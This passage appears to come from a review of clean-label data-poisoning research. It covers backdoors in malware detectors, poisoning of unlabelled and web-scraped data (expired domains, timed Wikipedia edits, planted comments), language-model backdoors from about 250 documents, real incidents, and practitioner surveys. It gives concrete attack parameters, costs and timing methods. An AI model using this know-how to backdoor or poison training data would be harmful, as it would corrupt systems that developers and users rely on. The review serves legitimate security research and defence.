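The pattern is a combination of values for a few of the features the detector reads. Severi and colleagues chose it using SHAP, which estimates how far each feature pushes a model towards calling a file malicious or harmless. They tried a conspicuous pattern, which gives important features values that are rare or only weakly associated with either label, so there is little other evidence to outweigh the poison. They also tried a blended pattern, which is harder to notice because it copies a combination already found in many harmless files.

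Most of the tests used EMBER, a public collection with 600,000 Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. EMBER describes each program with 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues attacked a neural network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They also tested the attack on PDF files and Android apps. The last column includes only malware that the models detected before the attack.

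| What the attacker can do | Model | Poison fraction | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set any feature directly (8 changed) | LightGBM | 1% | under 3% |
| Set any feature directly (32 changed) | Neural network | 1% | 5% |
| Set any feature directly (16 changed), without access to the victim's model | LightGBM | 1% | about 18% |
| Edit 17 features of real files and query the victim's model | LightGBM | 1% | 45% |
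| Edit 17 features of real files, with a fifth of the training data and no access to the model | LightGBM | 1% | about 89% |
| Edit 17 features of real files, with a fifth of the training data and no access to the model | LightGBM | 4% | about 60% |
| Edit up to 30 features of PDF files | Random forest | 1.5% | 21% |
| Edit up to 30 features of Android apps | Support vector machine | 2% | 43% |

Accuracy on unmarked files hardly changed in the main tests, so a company that checked only that accuracy would not notice the backdoor. The attacker also doesn't need much of the victim's data. When Severi and colleagues gave an otherwise unrestricted attacker only a fifth of the training set, the result changed by about four percentage points.

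Having to edit real files weakens the attack much more. Most EMBER features are hashed, which combines many properties of a program into a few numbers, so an attacker can't easily change a program to produce a chosen value. That leaves 35 features, only 17 of which can be changed independently. To keep Android apps working, Severi and colleagues only added entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and hardware needs. With PDF files, faults in the editing software limited them to 30 features.

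The files also have to keep working, and the labellers have to keep calling the poisoned ones harmless. Severi and colleagues tried to add the pattern to 100 harmless and 100 malicious Windows programs, then ran the modified programs in an isolated test system. Some programs couldn't be modified, usually because they were already too large. Every harmless program that could be modified kept its harmless label, and two commercial antivirus engines also classified them as harmless. Of the modified malicious programs, 61–66% still worked as intended. Overall, the attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless programs but only 47% of the malicious ones.

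This tests the labels better than most image experiments do, because it uses labellers much like those in the real system. It also shows that the backdoor depends less on fooling the labeller than on keeping the malware working. An attacker who writes the malware has an advantage because they can design the program to fit the pattern.

A poison fraction of 1% means 6,000 files in EMBER, but it would mean 100,000 in a company's collection of ten million. Severi and colleagues point out that submission services receive many files, so an attacker has plenty of harmless software to mark, but 100,000 uploads might attract attention.

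### Finding the marked files

Severi and colleagues tested three defences against attackers who could edit only the 17 features. Each defence looked for unusual groups among the harmless training files, using the 32 features that most influenced the model. The most successful was an isolation forest, which picks out examples that are easy to separate from the rest.

It found all 6,000 poisons with conspicuous patterns, and the models then detected at least 99% of the marked malware. It also removed between 11,000 and 15,400 clean harmless files, about 4–5% of the total. But when it used all the features instead of the top 32, it found only about 1% of the poisons, so a defender has to guess that the attacker will choose influential features.

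The isolation forest found only about 200 of the 6,000 poisons with blended patterns. Severi and colleagues conclude that this attack is very hard to stop, but it was also weak. At this poison fraction, the models still detected 83–85% of malware with a blended pattern, even without a defence. With conspicuous patterns, detection fell to 41–59% in most of the tests. The attacker therefore had to accept a weaker attack to stay hidden.

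A defender can also examine the trained model instead of the files. *Jigsaw Puzzle*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), tested a defence called MNTD against the blended pattern. MNTD trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Given one clean and one backdoored malware detector, it would score the backdoored one as more suspicious about 92% of the time. The attacker in this test used a poison fraction of 4%, which may have made the backdoor easier to find.

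### Protecting one malware family or one file

Yang, Chen and colleagues argue that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware. A backdoor that works for every malicious file leaves more evidence in the model than the attacker needs to. Their own attack, which gives the paper its name, looks for a pattern m that hides only the attacker's malware:

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1\, \ell(T+m,\ \text{harmless}) + \lambda_2\, \ell(R+m,\ \text{malicious}) + \lambda_3\, \ell(B+m,\ \text{harmless}) + \lambda_4 \|m\|_1$$

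T is the attacker's malware, R is all other malware and B is a set of harmless apps. Each ℓ measures how far a poisoned model's outputs are from those the attacker wants when the pattern is present. The last term keeps the pattern small, and the λs weight the terms. In the main tests, hiding the attacker's own malware had five times the weight of classifying either of the other groups correctly. The attacker doesn't have the victim's poisoned model, so they build a local one and alternate between improving the pattern and improving the model.

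The researchers tested the attack on about 150,000 Android apps, choosing ten malware families as the attacker's own. The poison was about 100 harmless apps with their original labels, or 0.1% of the training set. When the attacker knew the training data and the design of the detector, the pattern hid 74–98% of the malware in the chosen family. The pattern was only partly selective, since it also hid 9–66% of other malware when the researchers added it there. MNTD and three other defences failed to detect the attack reliably.

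The attacker often needs to know the training data well. With access to 10% of it, the success rate was 95% for one family but 49% for another. With access to 20%, the second family's rate rose to 91%.

These results come from changing feature values directly. Yang, Chen and colleagues put the pattern into working apps by transplanting code from harmless apps, which often introduced unwanted features. They report that the attack still worked and still got past MNTD, though it was slightly easier to detect.

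In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) narrowed the goal further, to hiding a single malicious file. For comparison, they first adapted feature collision to malware families. With 1% poison, LightGBM's detection of the chosen family fell from 95% to 47%, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 98% to 95%, which a company might notice. This comparison attack also changed features without ensuring that the files would still run.

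Shapira and colleagues' main attack adds the same sections to the chosen malware and to the harmless programs that most resemble it, without changing what any of the programs do. The researchers repeated the attack for 23,400 malware samples from EMBER and measured how much poison it needed.

| Detection rate of the chosen malware | Poison needed for LightGBM | Poison needed for a neural network |
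|---|---|---|
| At most 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| At most 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

Even at the highest poison fractions, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A company that tested its detector on samples from every malware family after retraining would also be unlikely to notice the poisoning, because the other files in the family don't carry the added sections.

The attack is difficult because it needs so many poisoned files. On EMBER, 7.5% is 45,000 files, and real training sets are much larger. Shapira and colleagues estimate that an attacker who uploaded the files directly would need a few million for complete success. They suggest that a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, could upload them without drawing attention to one source.

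They also suggest hiding the pattern in a contribution to a popular code library. Other companies' software would then include it, and their users would unknowingly submit the files. This avoids the uploads, but the attacker can no longer choose the files that most resemble the malware, so each file is less effective. The library's maintainers would also have to accept the contribution, and an attacker who can get hidden code into widely used software may have more direct ways to do harm.

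The estimate of millions doesn't apply to every malware backdoor. The Jigsaw Puzzle attack used about 100 apps, though on a smaller dataset and with a carefully optimised pattern. Without tests on the same data, it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the pattern and how much from the type of file or the detector.

### Making the antivirus engines assign the wrong label

In all of these malware attacks, the antivirus engines have to label the poison correctly. An attacker can do more with each file if the engines mislabel it. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system called Bi-Iocane that makes small changes to files, which can make the engines label malware harmless or harmless software malicious.

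The attack works because antivirus engines and learning-based detectors examine files differently. Engines rely heavily on matching known patterns, so a small change to a file can reverse the label they assign. A learning-based detector combines evidence from much more of the file, so the altered file looks almost the same to it as the original. If a company trains the detector on the altered file with its new label, the detector learns to misclassify the original too.

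Bi-Iocane tested 13 antivirus engines one at a time and got them to label 91% of malware as harmless on average. It also found a method that got ten of the engines to label 86% of harmless files as malicious.

Yang, Wang and colleagues then combined the 13 engines into one labelling service and trained eight detectors on its labels. The service called a file harmless only if every engine agreed. The attacker had 60 targets, half malicious and half harmless, and for each one added up to 100 altered files, or 0.06% of the training set. On average, the detectors misclassified 92.08% of the unaltered targets, and their accuracy on other files hardly changed. Under the strongest of six defences, the attack's average success rate was still 82.14%.

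The figure of 0.06% excludes the poison for the other targets, which brought the total to 3.7%. At the smallest total tested, 0.22%, the attack succeeded 56% of the time. However, in separate tests on one malicious program and one harmless one, 0.06% poison for a single target was enough to make all eight detectors misclassify it.

Combining the engines gave only limited protection. At the highest poison fraction, the success rate was 98% with labels from Microsoft Defender alone and 92% with labels from all 13 engines. On VirusTotal, a public service that runs more than 70 engines, the changes raised the average number of engines reporting malware from 0 to about 26 for 30 harmless files. Many dataset builders call a file malicious if ten or more engines flag it, so these files could receive false labels. For 30 malicious files, the average fell from 52 to 29, still far too many for a harmless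 label. The risk on VirusTotal is therefore clearer for a software company whose product is falsely labelled malicious than for users exposed to malware.

Yang, Wang and colleagues assumed that the victim would collect the altered files. They themselves added the poison to the training sets, so the experiments don't show how many uploads would reach a real company's training data or pass its checks.

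The attacker in these experiments sets no labels, but the attack depends on antivirus engines replacing a true label with a false one, so Bi-Iocane falls outside the semi-optimal model. The attack is closer to altering a picture so that a captioning program describes it wrongly. An earlier attack, AndroVenom, also exploited a difference between what the labeller and the model examine. It put malicious material in a part of Android apps that antivirus engines scan but common learning-based detectors ignore.

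Defenders need different checks for the two kinds of attack. A more reliable labeller could expose the false labels on Bi-Iocane's files, but would confirm the labels of the marked programs in Severi and colleagues' attack, because those programs are harmless.

### Unlabelled data and models that label for themselves

Some developers use semi-supervised learning, in which people label only a small part of the training data. The model learns from those examples, then guesses labels for the rest and trains on its guesses. Because the model assigns these labels itself, an attacker who adds unlabelled images doesn't have to fool a person or an antivirus engine.

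Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed how an attacker can mislead it. The attacker chooses a target image x* and a labelled image x′ from the class that the model should wrongly assign to the target. The attacker then adds a series of unlabelled blends of the two:

$$x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x^*$$

The image is x′ at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. The model gives the first image its correct label. The next one is nearly identical, so the model soon gives it the same label and trains on that. This repeats along the sequence until the model gives the target that label too.

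Suppose each image is a single number, with a labelled frog at 0, a labelled aeroplane at 12, and the target, also an aeroplane, at 10. Suppose also that the model labels an unlabelled image only when it is within 1 unit of a labelled one. The attacker adds unlabelled images at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The model labels the image at 1 "frog" in the first round, the image at 2 "frog" in the second, and the target "frog" in the tenth. The labelled aeroplane is closer to the target than the original frog is, but the target doesn't get its label because they are 2 units apart with no image between them.

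An attacker who added only the target would fail, since the model would probably label it correctly. The blends have to form a path from the labelled image to the target. Carlini found that placing more of them near the labelled image helped, and the best spacing tested was about three times as dense at the start of the path as at the end.

Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data was enough to make models assign a chosen label to a chosen image. Carlini compares this with about 1% for clean-label attacks on fully labelled data. In an unlabelled collection of 50,000 images, 0.1% is 50. Carlini also mentions an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, where 0.1% would be a million. The attacker also needs to know at least one of the labelled examples, whereas the unlabelled images may come from anywhere on the internet.

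More accurate semi-supervised learning methods were more vulnerable. They are accurate because they effectively spread labels from a few examples to similar ones, and the attack relies on the same process. A developer who chooses the most accurate method may therefore make the attack easier.

The attacker changes only inputs, but these examples have no original labels to keep, and the attack works only if the model mislabels the images near the target. An independent person would label those images as aeroplanes and break the path. But if people reviewed all the unlabelled images, the developer would lose the savings that make training on unlabelled data attractive. Carlini instead proposed two automatic defences to find and remove the poison. One tracks how the model learns each example during training, and in Carlini's tests it separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly.

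## What is observed in deployed data pipelines

In most experiments so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get it in from outside. A few groups have measured how much of a real dataset an outsider could reach, mostly without planting any poison.

### Buying expired web addresses

Image collections such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M list web addresses, so developers download the pictures from the original websites. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve new pictures from the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* calls this split-view poisoning, because developers receive different pictures from the ones the collection's maintainers saw.

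In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in ten collections, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale.

| Collection | Released | Pictures | Share on expired domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% |
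| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

An attacker could control 0.01% of any of the datasets for about $60 a year by first buying the domains that hosted the most images per dollar. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 images, far more than the 1,000 that the researchers replaced when they tested the effect on a model. But those 1,000 images needed suitable captions, so the researchers budgeted $1,000 for the domains.

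The attack reaches only developers who download a collection after the attacker has bought the domains. To see whether anyone was still downloading the collections, the researchers bought six domains from each one and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a visitor as downloading a collection only if it requested at least 90% of the collection's pictures on their domains and those pictures made up at least half of the visitor's requests there. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The logs don't show how many of these downloads went into a model that anyone used.

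Someone who buys an expired domain is a semi-optimal attacker with little need to make subtle changes. In the face collections, for example, the label is a person's name that the maintainers fixed years ago, and the buyer can put an entirely different picture under that name.

### Checking the downloads

After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the collections began to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. The check rejects slightly altered pictures as well as replaced ones, so an attacker gains nothing by keeping the changes small.

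The check also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing a picture or saving it in a new format. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who enforced the check would lose the other 1.8 million. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's hash. Three large collections released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes.

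### How much of a class one website supplies

The owner of an ordinary website controls far less. In a Google Images search by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the five largest sources together supplied only 20 of the first 100 frog images and 36 of the first 100 dog images, which suggests that few owners could supply even a tenth of a class.

These shares matter because many clean-label attacks need poison from a single class. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a tenth of one ImageNet class is 0.01% of the dataset. An attacker can buy the same share of the web collections for $60, but those pictures may be spread over thousands of subjects.

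They also tested larger shares of poisoned images in transfer learning, with 250 training images per class. When the attacker knew the network, feature collision succeeded 23% of the time with 50 poisons, 59% with 100 and 93% with 250, which meant altering every image in the class. With all 250 altered, the attack succeeded only 17% of the time against networks the attacker didn't know.

The search covered ten common subjects. For a rare subject, one website may supply a much larger share of the pictures. For example, a manufacturer's site might provide most of the photographs of its least popular product.

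### Text that anyone can post

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors soon undo most vandalism. Developers usually train on snapshots of the whole site, which Wikipedia made on the 1st and 20th of each month when the researchers studied it. The snapshot program worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach article i:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

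t₀ is the time the snapshot starts, and "prev" marks times from the previous snapshot. If the program reached an article nine hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again. An attacker who edits the article shortly before that time gets the edit into the snapshot, even if someone undoes it an hour later.

Most of the estimates were accurate to within about 30 minutes, and about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. The researchers calculated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Across 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledged that bans and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

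In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined 181,857 web pages from a late 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many pretraining datasets. They found comments under 3.4% of the pages, replaced them with poisoned text in saved copies, and ran the copies through the steps that developers use to clean such text.

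In these tests, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when a program extracted the text from the page. Then 28.8% of the pages passed a set of general rules, 40.4% of those passed an English-language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality filter. The chance that an attempt on a random page would reach the training data is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 0.0013$$

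or 0.13%. The 2025 study of backdoors in language models found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough. To get that many into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or post about 6,300 comments if they could pick out the pages that accept them. Live websites also have moderators and spam filters, which this simulation left out.

Advertisements didn't work as a way to poison the data, because their content doesn't appear in the text that the crawler saves. Graf and colleagues also trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text with planted opinions, such as a preference for one of two car makers. The models shifted towards the attacker's choice, but less than 15% of the effect remained in the larger ones after instruction tuning on clean data.

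These measurements show that outsiders can reach pretraining data, but not that they would need a semi-optimal attack, since anyone who writes a comment or an edit controls its labels too.

### Who writes the inputs and who sets the labels

| Source of the data | Who writes the inputs | Who sets the labels | What happens to a small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped images that people label | Website owners and people who post pictures | Hired annotators | Resizing or compression may weaken it; annotators will probably miss it |
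| Scraped images with their own captions | Website owners and people who post pictures | Usually the same people, unless a program rewrites the captions | Resizing or compression may weaken it; a hash check catches later changes |
| User uploads | Users | Other users, staff or a program, and sometimes the uploader | Software files usually arrive intact; many services compress photographs |
| Labelling contractors | Usually the developer | The contractor | The contractor normally has no chance to make one |
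| Purchased or downloaded datasets | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier can test in advance whether it survives common processing |
| Federated learning | Each participant | Usually the same participant | It stays intact, because the data never leaves the participant |

Scraped images that people label come closest to the usual clean-label experiment. The annotators are unlikely to stop the attack, since Han and colleagues report that professional inspectors missed most input-only poison across 16 attacks. Getting enough poisoned images into the dataset is harder, because the attacker doesn't know which images the developer will collect.

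Image processing is another obstacle. Heavy JPEG compression almost completely stopped Chen and colleagues' attack. Geiping and colleagues poisoned a model on Google's Cloud AutoML, so altered images can remain effective in a commercial training service. But they let pixel values change by up to 32, four times the limit in the 2021 benchmark, and they uploaded the poisoned dataset themselves, so the images didn't have to pass through a social network or a web crawler first.

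With user uploads, the attacker may be able to check the label before relying on it. Someone who submits a file to VirusTotal sees how each antivirus engine labels it, and can withhold similar files if the label isn't the one they want. Someone who posts a picture for an unknown developer to scrape can't see what label it gets.

A labelling contractor sets the labels but normally receives the inputs from the developer, so its powers are the opposite of a semi-optimal attacker's. A dishonest contractor would therefore flip labels. If the contractor also collects the inputs, it controls both.

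Anyone who publishes a finished dataset can choose both its features and its labels. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face offer datasets together with scripts that apply standard augmentation. Chen and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on correctly predicting whether the victim would use augmentation, so these scripts could help an attacker. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and ready-trained models can lead coding agents to run malicious code. A supplier of training data for such an agent can write both the instructions and the responses.

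A supplier who controls both the features and the labels may still keep the labels correct in case the buyer inspects a sample. If 1% of a large dataset has obviously false labels and the buyer checks 200 random examples, the chance of finding at least one false label is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the attacker needs false labels on only 0.1% of the examples, the chance falls to about 18%. Backdoors with false labels typically need less poison, so an attacker may prefer a few mislabeled examples to many correctly labeled ones.

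### Federated learning

In federated learning, too, attackers who keep labels correct often do so by choice. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* simulates cars that learn to recognise false safety messages, such as another vehicle's broadcast of an impossible position or speed. Each car trains a small neural network on its own labelled messages and combines its model with those of nearby cars.

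The attacker compromises some of the cars and alters their benign messages without changing the labels. The attack works better as the attacker compromises more cars. But the attacker could probably flip the labels instead, or send the other cars a false model update without changing the data. The paper weighs the effort the attack requires against its chance of success but doesn't compare the attack with either alternative.

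In the proposed defence, each car looks for benign-labelled messages that resemble malicious ones and relabels or discards them before training. This keeps the attack's success low in the simulation. The defence assumes that the attacker has changed only the data, because someone who controlled a car's software could switch the check off.

An outsider who broadcasts messages to honest cars would be a better example of a semi-optimal attacker. The cars would label the messages themselves, so the outsider would have to find messages that did harm under those labels. The experiments on a standard dataset of vehicle messages don't test this attack or involve a working fleet.

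### Documented incidents

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that separates incidents from exercises by researchers. It lists the purchase of expired domains as an exercise. An incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning" is much closer to a real semi-optimal attack.

In 2020 the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many variants of the same program to VirusTotal within a short time. The variants' code was 74–98% similar, and they all had the same compile time. McAfee found that the person had used metame, a program that rewrites the code of other programs. Several antivirus companies began to classify the variants as members of the ransomware family, although most of these files wouldn't run.

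The uploader supplied the inputs and the antivirus companies set the labels, as in Razmi and Xiong's threat model. Whether the labels were correct is debatable, because the files came from that ransomware but any that can't run can't lock a victim's files. Nothing suggests that the uploader optimised the files against a model, since metame is a general tool that makes variants of any program.

MITRE says that the variants poisoned the data behind the companies' models, but doesn't report any change in what the detectors caught. The uploader and motive are unknown. Someone who only wanted to see whether rewritten ransomware would escape detection might have left the same traces. The entry cites no further sources. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a separate database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's description, so it doesn't independently confirm the case.

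The best-documented poisoning incident involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users flooded it with racist and abusive messages, partly through a "repeat after me" command, and it began to produce similar messages unprompted. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours and apologised. This was not a clean-label attack, because the users chose the words that Tay learned to say, and it required no optimisation.

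Companies that filter abuse have also seen deliberate poisoning. Drawing on experience of Google's anti-abuse work, Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most common form was model skewing, in which attackers try to shift what a classifier accepts by polluting its training data. If a webmail filter learns from its users' reports, a spammer can do this by opening accounts, sending spam to them and reporting it as legitimate. The spammer then controls the labels as well as the messages, and so doesn't need clean-label poison. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes works without such accounts, but Mason had seen no spammer use an attack of that kind by 2008.

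Some groups now write false text for AI systems to collect. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The claim was false, so this wasn't clean-label poisoning. It may not have been training-data poisoning either, since a search summary can repeat a claim from a page the system has just retrieved.

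Break-ins are another possible route. The security company Trend Micro says it submitted a case to ATLAS based on a real data-poisoning attack on an AI model in a cloud container. This is weak evidence for clean-label poisoning, because an attacker who can write to the container may be able to replace the model itself. In another ATLAS case, from 2020, a badly configured server at the face-recognition company Clearview AI let an outside researcher reach the company's private code and the keys to stored video. MITRE notes that an intruder with access to the training data could have caused misclassifications, but doesn't report that anyone altered the data.

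None of these incidents shows a correctly labelled, optimised poison changing a deployed model. People have published images optimised with Glaze and Nightshade, but download counts for those tools are not evidence of how the images affected any developer's model.

### What a lack of reports can show

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes what attackers could do when it calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". The researchers who priced the expired domains also looked for signs that someone had already used them for an attack, by searching for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures.

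The original files were available for Conceptual Captions 3M. Among the domains that hosted more than ten pictures, one matched the pattern, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more suspicious domains, but their owners had let the registrations lapse and then renewed them. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had poisoned the collection through the larger expired domains.

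The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker. The researchers had no original files to compare, only the features that the CLIP model had computed from them. By this measure, at least 175 million pictures on more than four million domains had changed. The researchers inspected a few thousand of those domains and found nothing malicious, but a clean-label poison that closely resembled the original picture might not have counted as a change.

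Outside such searches, a lack of reports is stronger evidence that attacks are rare if attacks are likely to be noticed. Suppose there had been 20 successful attacks, each with an independent 50% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none of them would be about one in a million. If each had only a 5% chance of becoming public, it would be 36%.

Indiscriminate attacks lower a model's accuracy, which companies measure, so the lack of reports is reasonable evidence that large ones are rare. It is weaker evidence about targeted attacks and backdoors, which are harder to notice. A successful targeted attack may cause a single error in a model that already makes thousands, and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Companies also have reasons not to disclose the attacks they do find.

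The same problem affects the incidents that did become public. Tay's users and the person who uploaded the ransomware variants were easy to notice because they used crude methods and submitted data in bulk. Their cases show that some attackers can do without optimisation, but not how many others use it.

Even a company that suspects a targeted attack may struggle to confirm it. It would need to find the suspicious examples in the data used to train that version of the model, retrain several times with and without them, and check whether the error disappeared only without them. If the company had downloaded its pictures from the web and deleted them after training, it couldn't run this test by downloading them again, because the attacker might since have restored the originals.

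## What practitioners and official bodies report

Public incidents give an incomplete picture of how common attacks are, because attacks can go unnoticed. Researchers have also asked the people who build machine-learning systems which attacks they fear and who can reach their training data. The answers give a rough idea of how many systems an outsider could poison, but they contain almost nothing about labels.

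### What companies fear

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. At each, they spoke to a machine-learning developer and to someone responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. Most were based in the United States or Europe, and none was a startup.

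The interviewers went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Each organisation could pick only one.

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Finding out whether someone's data was used in training | 3 |
| Altering an input to fool the finished model | 2 |

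(The other five attacks got no votes. The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

Researchers have given this result a lot of weight. *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning*, for example, cites it as showing that poisoning is "the most feared threat". But nearly two-thirds of the organisations chose something else. The question was also about how much harm an attack would do, not how likely it was. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst said that phishing and ordinary malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

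Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first because so many people had heard of Tay. One financial company mentioned the chatbot when explaining its choice. The Tay incident wasn't clean-label poisoning, so a company worried about a repeat isn't necessarily worried about correctly labelled poison. The list had a single entry for poisoning and didn't separate clean-label attacks from other kinds.

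### How much training data outsiders can reach

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an early survey of practitioners, found some cases of real poisoning, but it was still unknown how many companies an attacker could poison. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tried to find out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners filled in at least part of an anonymous questionnaire, each answering for a single project. About half had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, so large organisations dominate this sample less than the Microsoft one.

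Only 6.6% of the practitioners said third parties could access their training data, while 71.6% said it was not accessible. A backdoor attacker must also be able to submit inputs to the finished model, and 4.7% reported that outsiders had both kinds of access.

These figures describe the finished dataset, but an attacker may still be able to alter the data at its source, as the buyers of expired domains could. Of the practitioners whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no data from public sources such as the internet, but about 42% took at least 1% of their data from them, and about 17% took more than half.

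Grosse and colleagues then compared the whole sample's answers with the share of training data that attackers alter in research papers, most of which came from the survey by Cinà and colleagues.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers whose attacker alters this share | Backdoor papers whose attacker alters this share | Practitioners who get this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
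| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |

(The last two percentages are upper estimates, and 20.7% of practitioners didn't answer.)

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly study the range that is rarest in practice. The questionnaire may make that range look rarer than it is, because it had no option between 15% and 25%, which is the middle of the range.

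A stronger reason to think the papers overstate how much data an attacker can alter is that web data comes from many sites. If a company gets 20% of its data from the web, one attacker will usually control only a few of the websites it comes from. The share from public sources is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a web-based attacker could alter than to an estimate of it.

This criticism applies mainly to indiscriminate attacks. In the comparison, "poisoning" means attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, and targeted attacks without a trigger count as backdoors. Many targeted clean-label attacks, such as gradient matching, need much less data.

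Only 7.7% of practitioners in the survey said that their model was publicly available, so an attacker will rarely have the exact parameters. But 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and if such a model is public, an attacker can study the same feature extractor that the victim reuses. The questionnaire didn't cover where the third-party models came from, so the number of companies exposed in this way is unknown.

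Over half of the practitioners worked with between 10 and 1,000 features per example, whereas even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An attacker who can change only 30 features, some of which might be a person's age or income, has far less room to hide a change than one who can adjust thousands of pixels. Experiments on images may therefore be a poor guide to systems with so few features.

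Grosse and colleagues put the survey's margin of error at about 6 percentage points. That figure doesn't account for bias in who took part, which is possible because they recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups for people who work with AI. Practitioners could report only the routes into their data they knew about, so the real exposure may be higher.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

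More recent studies don't settle whether companies have become more exposed or more worried. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. People with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. With only 12 people, this finding is uncertain, but it suggests that the developers who choose the training data may not be the people who worry about who supplied it.

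One of the 15 participants interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) raised data poisoning. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) describes a survey of security staff at banks and consulting firms, with questions about their concern over "adversarial AI". That term covers far more than poisoning, so the responses can't be compared directly with the answers from 2020.

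Developers' practices have changed since 2023, so the older figures are less reliable. For example, Grosse and colleagues didn't send their questionnaire to people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT. We can therefore learn little from their results about companies that now build products on someone else's language model and never see its training data.

### How NIST defines clean-label poisoning

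NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on predictive models partly by what the attacker can do. It lists six capabilities, including control of the training data, control of the inputs to the finished model, and the ability to query it. One of the six, "label limit", is a restriction. In clean-label poisoning, attackers "can only control the training examples but not their labels", whereas in regular poisoning they control both.

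This definition is close to Razmi and Xiong's. It depends on who controls the label and doesn't require the label to be true or the change to the input to be small, so it classifies some attacks differently from much of the research literature. Bi-Iocane, for example, would count as clean-label even though it relies on false labels from antivirus engines. An attack by a data supplier who could change the labels but leaves them correct to avoid suspicion would not count.

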